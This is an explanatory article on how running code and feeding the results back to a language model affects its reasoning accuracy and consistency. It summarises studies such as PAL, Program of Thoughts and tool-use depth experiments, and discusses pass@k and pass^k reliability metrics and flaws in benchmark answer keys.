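# Execution feedback in language-model reasoning, and what simulated feedback cannot catch

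## What execution feedback is, and what counts as reliable

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text so far. If it multiplies two twelve-digit numbers in text alone, it writes the digits the same way, and one wrong digit can make everything after it wrong. *AgentMath* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists large-number arithmetic, complex equations and geometry among the tasks where text-only reasoning still goes wrong. A common remedy is to have the model write a program for the calculation, run the program on a computer, and give the model the result before it continues.

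Execution feedback is the output, error message or test result that a language model gets back when its code is run. The code is usually Python, and the software that runs it is called the interpreter. Tool calls work the same way, with the model writing a request to other software, such as a customer database.

How much execution feedback helps depends on what performed the execution. It also depends on what counts as helping when a system may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another.

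### The loop

The model starts by reasoning in ordinary language. When it reaches a step worth computing, it writes a block of code between markers. In Luo and colleagues' system, generation pauses when the block ends. The surrounding software extracts the code and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computer where code can run without affecting outside systems. It then adds the output, error message or timeout notice to the context, the text the model reads before writing more. Generation resumes, and the model can use the result, repair the code or try another approach.

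*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) gives the cycle a compact form. Let *q* be the problem and *h*ₜ the context when the model writes its *t*-th piece of code. Then, in slightly simplified notation:

*c*ₜ = *f*(*q*, *h*ₜ),  *r*ₜ = *I*(*c*ₜ),  *h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ + *c*ₜ + *r*ₜ

Here *f* is the model, *c*ₜ the code, *I* the interpreter and *r*ₜ the result, and the plus signs mean "append". The model writes everything in the context except the problem and *r*ₜ.

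Google's documentation for its Gemini models, Google's *Code execution*, has a short example. The question is what the first 50 prime numbers add up to. The model first writes a plan in words: test each number in turn, keep the primes in a list until there are 50, and add them up. Then it writes a program, which in shortened form amounts to this:

```python
primes, n = [], 2
while len(primes) < 50:
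    if all(n % p for p in primes):
        primes.append(n)
    n += 1
print(sum(primes))
```

The interpreter returns one line:

```
5117
```

The model reads that line and ends its answer by stating that the sum is 5117. If the program had crashed, the model would have received the error message instead. Gemini can rewrite failed code up to five times.

Execution feedback takes at least one round and can take many more. On hard competition problems, Luo and colleagues' model averaged about 27 interpreter calls per solution during training. Many sandboxes also keep their state, which is everything an environment carries over from one action to the next, so later code can use files or variables that earlier code created. *Executing as You Generate* (2026) describes the usual pattern as finishing the code before running any of it, but cites a method, EG-CFG, that tests each line as the model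 writes it.

The result normally comes back as text, even when the problem does not start as text. *AIR* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, requires its sandbox to return every result as text, then adds it to the reasoning so far as input for the next round. So a program can compute the right value and still be useless if it never prints that value.

### Where the feedback comes from

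The model would receive the same line, 5117, whether an interpreter computed it, a stand-in for another system returned it, or a language model guessed it.

In the prime-number example, an interpreter ran the code, so the feedback came from real execution. In predicted execution, a language model guesses what code would output without running it. Luo and colleagues had to deal with such guesses when they prepared their training data. They started from long solutions written entirely in words and had a second model, the teacher, replace the heavy calculations with code and predict what it would print. They then ran the code and replaced the predicted outputs with the real ones. Because a changed number can contradict the sentences around it, they had another model check each solution for coherence, and they removed the incoherent ones or turned them back into plain text.

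Prediction is useful for steps that an interpreter can't run. Chain of Code, a method that *Executing as You Generate* also discusses, runs the steps an interpreter can handle and has the language model emulate the others. For instance, no Python function reliably decides whether a sentence is sarcastic, so a model's guess may be the best answer available, but it is still a guess even if the lines before and after it were executed.

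A simulator stands in for the real environment, meaning the live system, physical world or people the task ultimately concerns. *τ-bench* (2024) uses one to test customer-service agents. According to *CAST* (2026), the retail half of *τ-bench* has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and gives the agent 15 tools, seven of which change the stored records. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy while handling returns, exchanges and cancellations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes this setting as well suited to exposing failures such as breaking policy or misreading what the customer wants.

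When an agent cancels an order in τ-bench, code runs and a record changes. The environment is still a simulator, because there is no real shop and no customer waiting for a refund. A test of whether feedback is real therefore has to consider what the question was about, not just whether code ran.

When Python adds 2 and 3, it performs addition rather than simulating it, because a sum is abstract and a procedure that correctly arrives at 5 has added. The philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2014) makes a similar distinction in discussing an argument about whether a computer could be conscious. It says that a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet, but that simulation does seem to work for abstract things.

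Python computes 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004 because it stores ordinary decimals in binary with limited precision. That is wrong if the question was about exact decimals, but a second calculation with exact fractions is enough to find the error, without any check outside the computer.

Now suppose the program models a bridge. For a simple beam resting on supports at both ends under an even load, the textbook formula for the sag in the middle is 5*wL*⁴/(384*EI*), where *w* is the load per metre, *L* the span, *E* the stiffness of the material and *I* a quantity that depends on the shape of the cross-section. A steel beam with a span of 20 metres, a load of 10 kilonewtons per metre and an *I* of 0.005 m⁴ should sag by about 21 millimetres, and Python computes this correctly. But if rust has reduced the real beam's *I* by a fifth, the beam sags by about 26 millimetres, and someone has to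 measure the bridge to find that out, because rerunning the program will only give 21 again. The Wikipedia article *Computer simulation* says that one can establish the reliability of some models by comparing them with real outcomes.

The same run is therefore real execution of the formula and a simulation of the bridge. This working distinction is probably not a complete theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* expresses doubt that any single definition of computer simulation would be adequate. To judge feedback, it is usually enough to ask where one would have to look to find a mistake.

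### Accuracy, pass@k and pass^k

Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Accuracy is the share of attempts that succeed. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is called pass@k, and the chance that all *k* succeed is called pass^k, a measure that *τ-bench* introduced.

If every attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. For a system that succeeds 90% of the time:

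| Attempts (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 8 | 99.999999% | 43.0% |

The relevant column depends on the use. *τ-bench* associates pass@k with tasks such as programming, where good tests exist. A developer can generate four programs, run the tests and keep one that passes. Without a way to recognise the good attempt, a high pass@k is much less useful. Pass^k is the relevant measure for customer service, since each customer gets one conversation and cannot pick the best of four.

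Testers don't know *p*, so they have to estimate it from a limited number of trials. If *c* of *n* trials on a task succeed, the *τ-bench* estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n* trials. Five successes in six trials give 5/15, or 33%, for pass^4. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but this overestimates pass^4 on average. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the six trials include a success.

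Both measures are averages over tasks, so accuracy is a poor guide to either. One agent might succeed 90% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Both have 90% accuracy, but the first has a pass^4 of 65.6% and the second has a pass^4 of 90%. The second agent is much easier to work with, provided somebody knows which tasks not to give it.

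pass^k has limits as a definition of reliability. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that *τ-bench* examines consistency alone, and adds separate tests of robustness, which it probes by perturbing the tasks, and of fault tolerance, which it probes by making things break. An agent could repeat a task perfectly a hundred times and still fail when the customer words the request differently.

### Humanity's First Exam

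In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that combines repetition with some variation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 elementary prompts in 136 families of four. In one prompt, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the other prompts in a family change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of sixteen correct answers.

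The top five of the 18 models reached 96% to 98% on single attempts. When every attempt on a family had to succeed, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest model scored 18.6%. The top five all scored 100% on the family version of pass@4, so a lack of ability does not explain their failures.

The drop is large, but smaller than it would be if the errors were independent. Sixteen independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, would all be right only about 61% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster. The leading models are dependable on most families and erratic on a few, so they are closer to the second of the two imaginary agents than to the first. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

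Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one model on a panel of five got it wrong at least once in four tries, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday questions in general. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on the exam with a single attempt, below the leading models.

The exam also tests models without external tools, so they cannot run code. Kelly and colleagues restricted it to single-turn tasks so that the scores would reflect the model alone. The exam provides evidence that consistency matters and that single-attempt scores hide inconsistency, but it doesn't show how execution affects consistency.

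Small error rates compound over long tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, observes that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks. At 97% accuracy per step, with independent errors, failure becomes more likely than success at 23 steps, and a 27-step solution would succeed about 44% of the time. That calculation assumes that nothing catches the model's mistakes, but execution feedback might catch some.

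In the prime-number program, a misspelt variable name would stop the run, and the interpreter would return an error message identifying the problem. If the program had 49 in place of 50, it would run without an error and print 4888, the correct sum of the wrong list. This is a translation error, a mistake in turning the problem into code, and the program would print 4888 however many times it ran. Any use of the loop therefore raises the question of which errors the feedback exposes and which it misses.

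## Writing a calculation as a program

When a language model writes a calculation as a program, it chooses the variables and operations, and the interpreter does the arithmetic. The model still has to understand the question. In 2022 this method raised scores on school maths by six to nine percentage points, and by far more where the numbers were large. Current models rarely make mistakes in school arithmetic, so the remaining gains are mostly on harder tests.

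### A loan, line by line

Suppose someone borrows 12,000 at 8.4% a year. The lender charges interest monthly at 0.7%, and the borrower repays 350 a month. How many payments will there be, and how large will the last one be? A model might write this:

```python
balance = 12000
rate = 0.084 / 12
payment = 350
count = 0
while balance > 0:
    balance = balance * (1 + rate)
    last = min(payment, balance)
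    balance = balance - last
    count = count + 1
print(count, round(last, 2))
```

The interpreter returns:

```
40 120.09
```

The borrower makes 39 payments of 350 and a 40th payment of about 120. Some lines of the program depend on the model's interpretation of the loan, and others are only bookkeeping.

| Line | Judgement behind it |
|---|---|
| `balance = 12000` | This is the sum owed at the start |
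| `rate = 0.084 / 12` | The yearly rate splits into twelve equal monthly charges |
| `payment = 350` | The borrower pays this every month |
| `count = 0` | None |
| `while balance > 0:` | Payments continue until nothing is owed |
| `balance = balance * (1 + rate)` | Interest comes before the payment, on the whole balance |
| `last = min(payment, balance)` | The final payment covers only what is left |
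| `balance = balance - last` | None |
| `count = count + 1` | None |
| `print(count, round(last, 2))` | The question asks for these two numbers, and rounding can wait until the end |

Even the rounding is a choice, since a real lender would probably round to the cent every month, which could change the last payment by a few cents. If the model got one of the bigger choices wrong, the program would still run without an error.

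Once the program is written, the interpreter does the arithmetic. In the first month it adds 84 of interest to the 12,000 loan, giving 12,084, and subtracts the payment of 350, leaving 11,734. It then repeats the procedure 39 times. As an algebraic check, the balance after *n* full payments is 50,000 − 38,000 × 1.007ⁿ, where 50,000 is 350/0.007 and 38,000 is 50,000 minus the loan. The balance reaches zero at *n* ≈ 39.34, so the fortieth payment is smaller than 350.

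Without that formula, a model working in text would have to write out all 40 months, with a chance of error in each. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* that a chain of 50 additions, each with a 90% chance of being right, succeeds less than 1% of the time. A program for the loan calculation needs only a few lines, however long the loan lasts.

### The first results, in 2022

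Two groups published this idea in November 2022. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) called their version program-aided language models, and Chen and colleagues called theirs program of thoughts. Both groups built on chain-of-thought prompting, which shows a model a few problems with solutions written out in words, so that it writes its own steps before answering. They rewrote the solutions as Python and left the model unchanged. Most of their experiments used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code.

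On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Gao and colleagues measured 65.6% accuracy when the model reasoned in words and 72.0% when it wrote programs. Chen and colleagues, using somewhat different prompts, measured 63.1% and 71.6%.

In PAL, the model wrote one program, the interpreter ran it once, and the output counted as the answer. The model never read the output, so there was no feedback loop yet. Chen and colleagues did return results to the model on one set of multiple-choice questions. For one question, a program computed that two trains would meet after 2.05 hours, and the model still had to convert this to a time of day, a little after 1 p.m., to match one of the options.

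The arithmetic in GSM8K is fairly easy. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that half of its numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so they made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1% for reasoning in words, but only to 61.2% for PAL. (These figures come from their results table; their running text has 20.1% and 61.5%.) Putting large numbers in the worked examples barely helped reasoning in words.

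Gao and colleagues checked whether the large numbers had harmed the reasoning or just the arithmetic by comparing 25 text solutions with the solutions to the original questions. The steps were nearly identical in 16 of them. One question concerned a bumper-car rink with 9,318,738 red cars, two fewer green cars, and three times as many blue cars as green ones. The model got all three numbers right, but when it subtracted them from a total of 75, it wrote −55,828,829 instead of −46,593,607.

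That example also shows that the altered questions can be unrealistic, since a rink can't have a negative number of yellow cars. The answer key is also imperfect. Where PAL had solved the original question, Gao and colleagues put the new number into PAL's own program and took the output as the correct answer. For most of the other questions, they generated more programs until one gave the original answer, and they worked out the last 50 by hand. A program that was right by luck on the original question could therefore put a wrong answer into the key, and PAL would be marked correct for repeating it. They checked 25 programs and found no errors, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. Such errors could not explain a gap of 38 points, though its exact size is less certain than the reported decimal places imply.

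PAL also dropped 11 points, even though Python multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as small ones. Apart from any errors in the answer key, the model must sometimes have written a different program when the number changed.

Chen and colleagues tested financial questions, which involve large numbers without any artificial changes. FinQA asks about company reports, where figures often run into the millions. Codex scored 64.5% on FinQA when it wrote programs and 40.4% when it answered in text, even though they marked the text answers more leniently by accepting small numerical errors.

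### What the model still has to do

Arithmetic seems not to be the only difficulty, since adding a calculator helps less than writing a program. Other researchers had already tried running the equations in a text solution through a calculator, and Gao and colleagues report that this improved Codex by only 2.3 points on GSM8K, compared with 6.4 for PAL. Chen and colleagues blame the rigid way in which such a calculator is attached, because it corrects only the equations it can pick out of the text.

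Variable names also affect a model's accuracy, even though Python runs a program the same way whether a variable is called `balance` or `b`. When Gao and colleagues replaced the meaningful names in their examples with single letters, accuracy fell from 71.8% to about 59%, below the 63.1% for reasoning in words in that experiment. Adding comments to explain the letters raised it to 69.0%. Chen and colleagues saw a similar fall, from 71.6% to 60.2%.

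Writing the solution as a single expression lowered accuracy more, to 47.8% in Gao and colleagues' version of this test and 45.8% in Chen and colleagues'. The interpreter can easily evaluate a long expression, but the model seems to need separate steps to work out what the expression should be.

The model also has to be able to program. Gao and colleagues tested three successive versions of an OpenAI text model, comparing calculations written as programs with calculations written in words. Using programs lowered the first version's accuracy from 26.5% to 8.6%, but raised the second's from 46.9% to 65.8% and the third's from 65.3% to 69.8%. The third version gained less than the second because it was already much more accurate in words.

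Chen and colleagues examined 198 of their method's failures on numerical questions about financial tables and text. In 47% the program used the wrong values, in 33% it had the wrong logic, and in 15% it had both faults. They judged the other 5% to be correct answers that the test had marked wrong. Every real failure in this sample therefore came from translating the question into a program, not from arithmetic.

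### Altered questions in 2026

GSM-Hard uses enlarged numbers, so it tests arithmetic more than understanding. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) instead used GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K questions but keeps their structure and difficulty. Kutakh ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions.

The model answered each question in three ways: by reasoning in words, by writing a single program as in PAL, and by writing code one step at a time and receiving each result before continuing. The third method is a form of the full loop, with up to 15 rounds. The final column below gives the share of pairs with both answers right, calculated from Kutakh's counts.

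| Method | Original | Altered | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Code in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 93.9% |

Reasoning in words scored slightly higher in every comparison. Kutakh also counted the questions that "broke", meaning the model solved the original but not the altered version. There were 18 with words, 31 with one program and 25 with code in steps. His test gave a *p*-value of 0.096, so differences this large would appear about one time in ten even if the methods were equally robust. As he acknowledges, the test assumes separate questions for each method, but he used the same ones for all three.

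The 1,000 pairs also contain many variants of the same question, including one about corn and cannoli that appears 11 times. On its altered version, each code method failed nine times and reasoning in words failed twice, so this question accounts for roughly half of the single program's extra breaks and nearly all of those for code in steps. The question is also ambiguous, because Allan has 40 cannoli, buys 60 more, and buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could mean 40 fewer than 60 or 40 fewer than 100.

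All three methods failed on another question every time. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long, her flowers grow 12 inches wide, and she must leave 1.5 feet between plants. She already owns 17 flowers and can buy more at $6 each. The model kept answering about $162, but the answer key has $342. Allowing 1.5 feet per plant and ignoring the plant's width gives $342, while allowing 2.5 feet per plant and rounding down to 44 plants gives $162. But 45 plants with 44 gaps fill the bed exactly, so the bill should be $168. Kutakh suggests trying such questions on people to see whether the questions themselves are at fault. Here the answer key seems at least partly at fault, and running more code would not reveal that.

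The loop failed more clearly on a question about a man who writes to three pen pals. He sends each of them two five-page letters a week, at six minutes a page, so he spends three hours a week writing. When the model wrote code in steps, it answered six hours on all eight copies of the original question. Kutakh thinks it also counted the letters the man received. The other two methods gave the right answer every time.

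The set-up was somewhat unfavourable to code. In the single-program condition, Kutakh began the model's reply with the first line of a program, so the model had to start coding before it could discuss the question in words. GSM-Symbolic was also public before the model's training ended, and he notes that memorised solutions would help the text method most. Still, these results give no sign that code makes a capable model steadier on easy questions.

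Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, presented each of 85 algebra problems as a story, as an equation and as a description of that equation in words. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's openly available Llama 3.3. The models had to reply with only Python code in one condition and only a final answer in the other.

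The comparison overstates the advantage of code because a program lets the model write out intermediate steps, while the second condition forbids written reasoning. Gao and colleagues' results on GSM8K suggest how much this can matter. Codex scored 19.7% when it had to answer immediately, so PAL's lead would have been 52 points against that baseline instead of six.

Even with this advantage for code, the overall differences in accuracy were small, though statistically significant for stories and equations. The difference for equations described in words was not significant. The largest effect size, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.073. If the two conditions had equal numbers of answers, this is a difference of at most about seven percentage points. The significance may be overstated. The published statistics imply about 2,500 answers per test, but 85 problems, five models and two conditions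 give only 850. The data therefore presumably include repeats or close variants, which the test treats as independent.

Nath and colleagues found that models were still sensitive to the form of the question when they wrote code, and the gap between Llama's results on its best and worst forms grew. Code also introduced new failures. A program could crash, or the model could break the rule to write only code, which caused most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures. A developer might fix these with a retry or a more forgiving parser, but this would add some delay, and the models were already generally slower when writing code.

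### Scores with and without tools

On school maths, the advantage of programs has declined as models have improved. In Chen and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, programs raised accuracy by 8.5 points with Codex and by 5.2 points with GPT-4 (from 92.0% to 97.2%). With Claude Haiku 4.5, Kutakh's single-program method scored 0.7 points lower than reasoning in words on the original questions. The prompts differ, so this is only a rough trend. Gains in points also understate the benefit for a strong model, because programs removed nearly two thirds of GPT-4's errors on GSM8K but less than a quarter of Codex's.

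Harder tests left more room. GPT-4 gained 12 points from programs on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, and nearly 16 on FinQA.

For more recent models, the clearest comparison is on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% with code execution. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives scores with and without "tools" on CharXiv, a test of reasoning about scientific charts, but doesn't define the term. A page of notes on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a broad test of expert knowledge, gives a similar pair of scores for Claude Mythos Preview.

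| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 100% | 5.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0% | 100% | 13.0 |
| CharXiv | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 84.5% | 88.7% | 4.2 |
| CharXiv | Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.0% | 88.3% | 11.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |

Only the AIME rows isolate code execution. AIME suits it because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a program can often search through the possible answers. On Humanity's Last Exam the tools included web search, so some of the gain may come from looking things up. On both AIME and CharXiv, the lower-scoring model gained more, and on CharXiv tools nearly closed the gap between the two models.

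Some of the main announcements of late 2026 don't report scores both with and without tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score on Humanity's Last Exam only with tools, at 57.2%. Google DeepMind's benchmark table for Gemini 4 doesn't give both scores for any test. This makes some sense for models that people mostly use with tools, but it means that the best comparison for code alone, the one on AIME, is already a year old.

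None of these sources reports pass^k both with and without code. OpenAI does report that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on a software reverse-engineering test in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The second figure is pass@4, which counts a task as solved if at least one of the four attempts succeeds.

Pass^4 can't be calculated from accuracy alone, because it also depends on how the failures are spread over the tasks. If attempts are independent, Claude Sonnet 5's pass^4 on CharXiv could be from 35% to 77% without tools and from 61% to 88% with them. These ranges overlap, so the 11-point gain in accuracy doesn't establish that the model became more consistent.

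Some older evidence concerns a related kind of reliability, calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. In *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues compared PAL with chain-of-thought prompting on five datasets, using LLaMA and OpenAI models, and found that PAL was better calibrated. For consistency, the closest measurement is probably the last column of Kutakh's results, where the model had to solve both versions of a question. Reasoning in words scored about two points higher there than writing a program, but the questions were easy and only one small model was tested.

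## Whether the gain comes from the code or from running it

If a language model works through the 40 monthly steps of the loan example in text and gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all 40 right only 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). For a 30-year mortgage with 360 payments, the figure is below 3%. An interpreter avoids this compounding error because it repeats the same step without slips.

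Writing code might also help by making the model name its quantities and put the steps in order. The earlier experiments with variable names suggest that this affects how well the model reasons. Comparing reasoning in words with running a program changes both the form of the reasoning and what carries it out. To separate the two effects, researchers need a condition in which the model writes a program but has to work out the output itself.

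### The same program, traced and run

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included that condition. It tested six models on 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of task, including long arithmetic, sorting, string matching and route planning. With three random seeds, this produced 20,034 sets of answers to compare.

| Condition | What the model writes | What works out the answer | Accuracy |
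|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Reasoning without any code | The model | 17.21% |
| Traced code | A Python program, then a description of what it does when it runs | The model | 17.37% |
| Run code | The same program | Python | 48.84% |

Models did no better when they traced code than when they reasoned in words. The difference was 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61. Running the code added 31.47 points. Python ran the same programs that the models had traced, so better programs can't explain the gain.

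Tracing changed accuracy by between −1.2 points (GPT-4o mini) and +0.8 points (Codestral, a coding model from Mistral), while running the code added at least 23 points for each of the six models.

### Where the 31 points come from

Running a program can only beat tracing it if the program is right, and tracing can only beat running if the program is wrong or fails to run. Tong and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let *C* be the event that running the program gives the correct answer. Let *e* be the chance that the model mis-traces a program when *C* holds, and *r* the chance that it gets the right answer anyway when *C* doesn't hold. The error rates are then:

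error when run = 1 − P(*C*)

error when traced = P(*C*)·*e* + (1 − P(*C*))·(1 − *r*)

Multiplying out the last term gives 1 − P(*C*) − (1 − P(*C*))·*r*. Subtracting the error when run leaves:

extra error from tracing = P(*C*)·*e* − (1 − P(*C*))·*r*

Here P(*C*)·*e* is the share of all cases that only running the code gets right, and (1 − P(*C*))·*r* is the share that only tracing it gets right. Tong and colleagues measured these as 33.08% and 1.61%, which gives the 31.47-point difference. The other two entries below follow from the accuracies.

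| | Running gives the right answer | Running fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing gives the right answer | 15.76% | 1.61% |
| Tracing gives a wrong answer | 33.08% | 49.55% |

Dividing 33.08 by the 48.84% of cases with a correct program gives *e* ≈ 68%, so the models mis-traced about two thirds of the correct programs. Dividing 1.61 by the other 51.16% gives *r* ≈ 3%. This is an upper bound on how often tracing a faulty program leads to the right answer, because the model may have answered from the question without using its program.

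In the right-hand column, 51% of cases failed even though Python executed every program faithfully. About 70% of the failures that Tong and colleagues classified were wrong answers from programs that ran to the end. The rest were crashes (12%), syntax errors (9%) and timeouts (9%). A model that saw an error message might have repaired some of these, but Python ran each program once and the model never saw the result. The study therefore measures the value of execution without the rest of the feedback loop.

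Some of the 51% may come from the benchmark itself. In ten of the 40 task types, including sorting, scheduling and some shortest-path problems, no model succeeded in any condition. A very short Python program can sort a list, so a score of zero looks more like a mismatch in answer format than a failure to find the algorithm.

The gain also varied by task. On six NP-hard tasks, a class of problems with no known fast general method, accuracy was 16.8% when the model traced the code and 69.7% when Python ran it. These tasks account for over half of the overall gain. Python had access to PuLP, a library that passes optimisation problems to a ready-made solver. If a program called that solver, the model had to imitate code it could not see. That is hardly a fair test of tracing, though access to such software is one of the real advantages of an interpreter. On the four tasks whose running time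 grows in proportion to the input, running the code added only 2.5 points.

### How far the result extends

Most of the six models were small or old by the standards of 2026. Tong and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on a subset of 350 problems and found the same ordering with smaller gaps. But they counted far fewer answers in some conditions than in others, apparently because they left out the ones their software couldn't parse. For Claude Opus 4.6, they counted 330 answers in words, 158 for traced code and 138 for run code. The table adds a stricter score that counts every missing answer as wrong.

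| Model and scoring | Words | Traced code | Run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, as reported | 42.6% | 41.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.4, missing answers wrong | 42.6% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, as reported | 52.7% | 73.4% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, missing answers wrong | 49.7% | 33.1% | 30.6% |

GPT-5.4 gained 9 to 13 points from execution, depending on the scoring. The Claude results reverse when the scoring changes, so they support neither conclusion. The stricter score is probably too harsh, because a badly formatted answer may still contain the right number. But the reported score leaves out more than half of the problems in two of the three conditions.

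The claim that code and words are equally good for reasoning has weaker support than the claim about execution. Tong and colleagues support it with a theorem that treats a solution in words as a solution in code plus random variation in phrasing. The theorem assumes that this variation carries no information about the answer, so it can't show that words add nothing useful.

They also tested the idea directly by having models translate their programs into ordinary reasoning and then answer the questions using that reasoning. In the main test, this worked about as well as the models' original reasoning. But in a follow-up with Claude Haiku 4.5, the translated reasoning did worse at every setting, by 4.5 to 13.3 points. Models may lose some information when they put reasoning into code instead of words, or the translation may just be poor.

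### A task built to separate the two

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested stronger models on a puzzle whose length they could control. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.)

The puzzle has a hidden formula that turns a row of zeros and ones into a single 0 or 1. The formula is made of terms, each with an on-off switch and three of twelve data bits. A term equals 1 if its switch is on and all three of its bits are 1. The formula outputs the exclusive-or of the terms, which is 1 when an odd number of them equal 1. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 example rows with their outputs, and has to name the three bits in the next term. There are 220 possible choices, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time.

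In every example, the next term's switch is on and all later ones are off. The solver computes the combined value of the known terms and compares it with the output. For instance, if the known terms come to 1 and the output is 0, the next term must equal 1, because two ones cancel. Every row where the next term equals 1 must contain its three hidden bits, so the solver looks for the bits those rows share.

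The method is the same for 15 known terms as for 255, and only the amount of bookkeeping grows. With 127 known terms, about half of them switched on in each row, the solver has to evaluate some 2,000 terms across the 32 rows. Even at 99.9% accuracy per term, the chance of making no errors would be about 13%. With 255 known terms, it would be under 2%.

Koplow and colleagues gave these puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both with high reasoning effort. The table gives correct answers out of completed attempts.

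| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, code execution | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| 127 | 3/100 | 50/50 | 3/100 | 49/50 |
| 255 | 1/100 | 44/46 | 0/100 | 49/50 |

Four more of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts with tools ended in server errors. If those count as failures, its success rate is 88% with tools and 1% without. The samples are fairly small, and even 50 out of 50 is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, but sampling error could not plausibly explain a gap this large.

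These results alone don't show that the gain came from running the code, since writing a program might itself have helped the models find the method. To check this, Koplow and colleagues used two much smaller models, the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter "Thinking" versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. They let each model solve a puzzle with 31 known terms by running code. Then they kept the whole conversation, including the working program and its output, gave the model new examples for the next term, and told it that it could no longer run code. The model could make one prediction and revise it three times.

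Accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The smaller model scored zero, down from 0.2% on its initial prediction, and the larger one stayed at 0.4%. Both had a correct method but could not carry it out by hand. Koplow and colleagues did not repeat this test with the frontier models, so the same explanation is likely but untested for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

Running code did not make the total amount of text processed much larger. With 31 known terms, the largest increase was about 35%, and the 30-billion-parameter models often used less text with tools than without.

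This puzzle is close to the best possible case for tools. All the information is in the prompt, the rules are exact, and a short program solves every instance. Running the program also settles the question, which it could not do for the rusty bridge. Nearly every program is correct and nearly every attempt to do the same work by hand fails, so by Tong and colleagues' formula, execution adds almost 100 points. School word problems are near the other extreme. Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning in words, got so few of Kutakh's original questions wrong that a perfect program could have added at most 2.1 points.

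### What tools make possible in theory

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove two theorems about what a model can produce with tools but not without them. They define a model's support as the set of all texts it has a nonzero probability of producing. Because a language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, they also use the empirical support, which includes only texts whose probability is at least some threshold ε.

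One theorem uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of *m* bits for each new input and repeats that string whenever it gets the same input again. Suppose a problem requires the oracle's output for a particular input. A model with access can look it up, while a model without access has to guess, with a 2⁻ᵐ chance of being right. If the two models are otherwise identical:

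P(solution without the tool) = P(solution with the tool) × 2⁻ᵐ

With 20 bits, a solution that the tool-using model finds half the time has a chance of about one in two million without the tool. For any threshold between those two probabilities, the solution is in the tool-using model's empirical support but not in the other model's.

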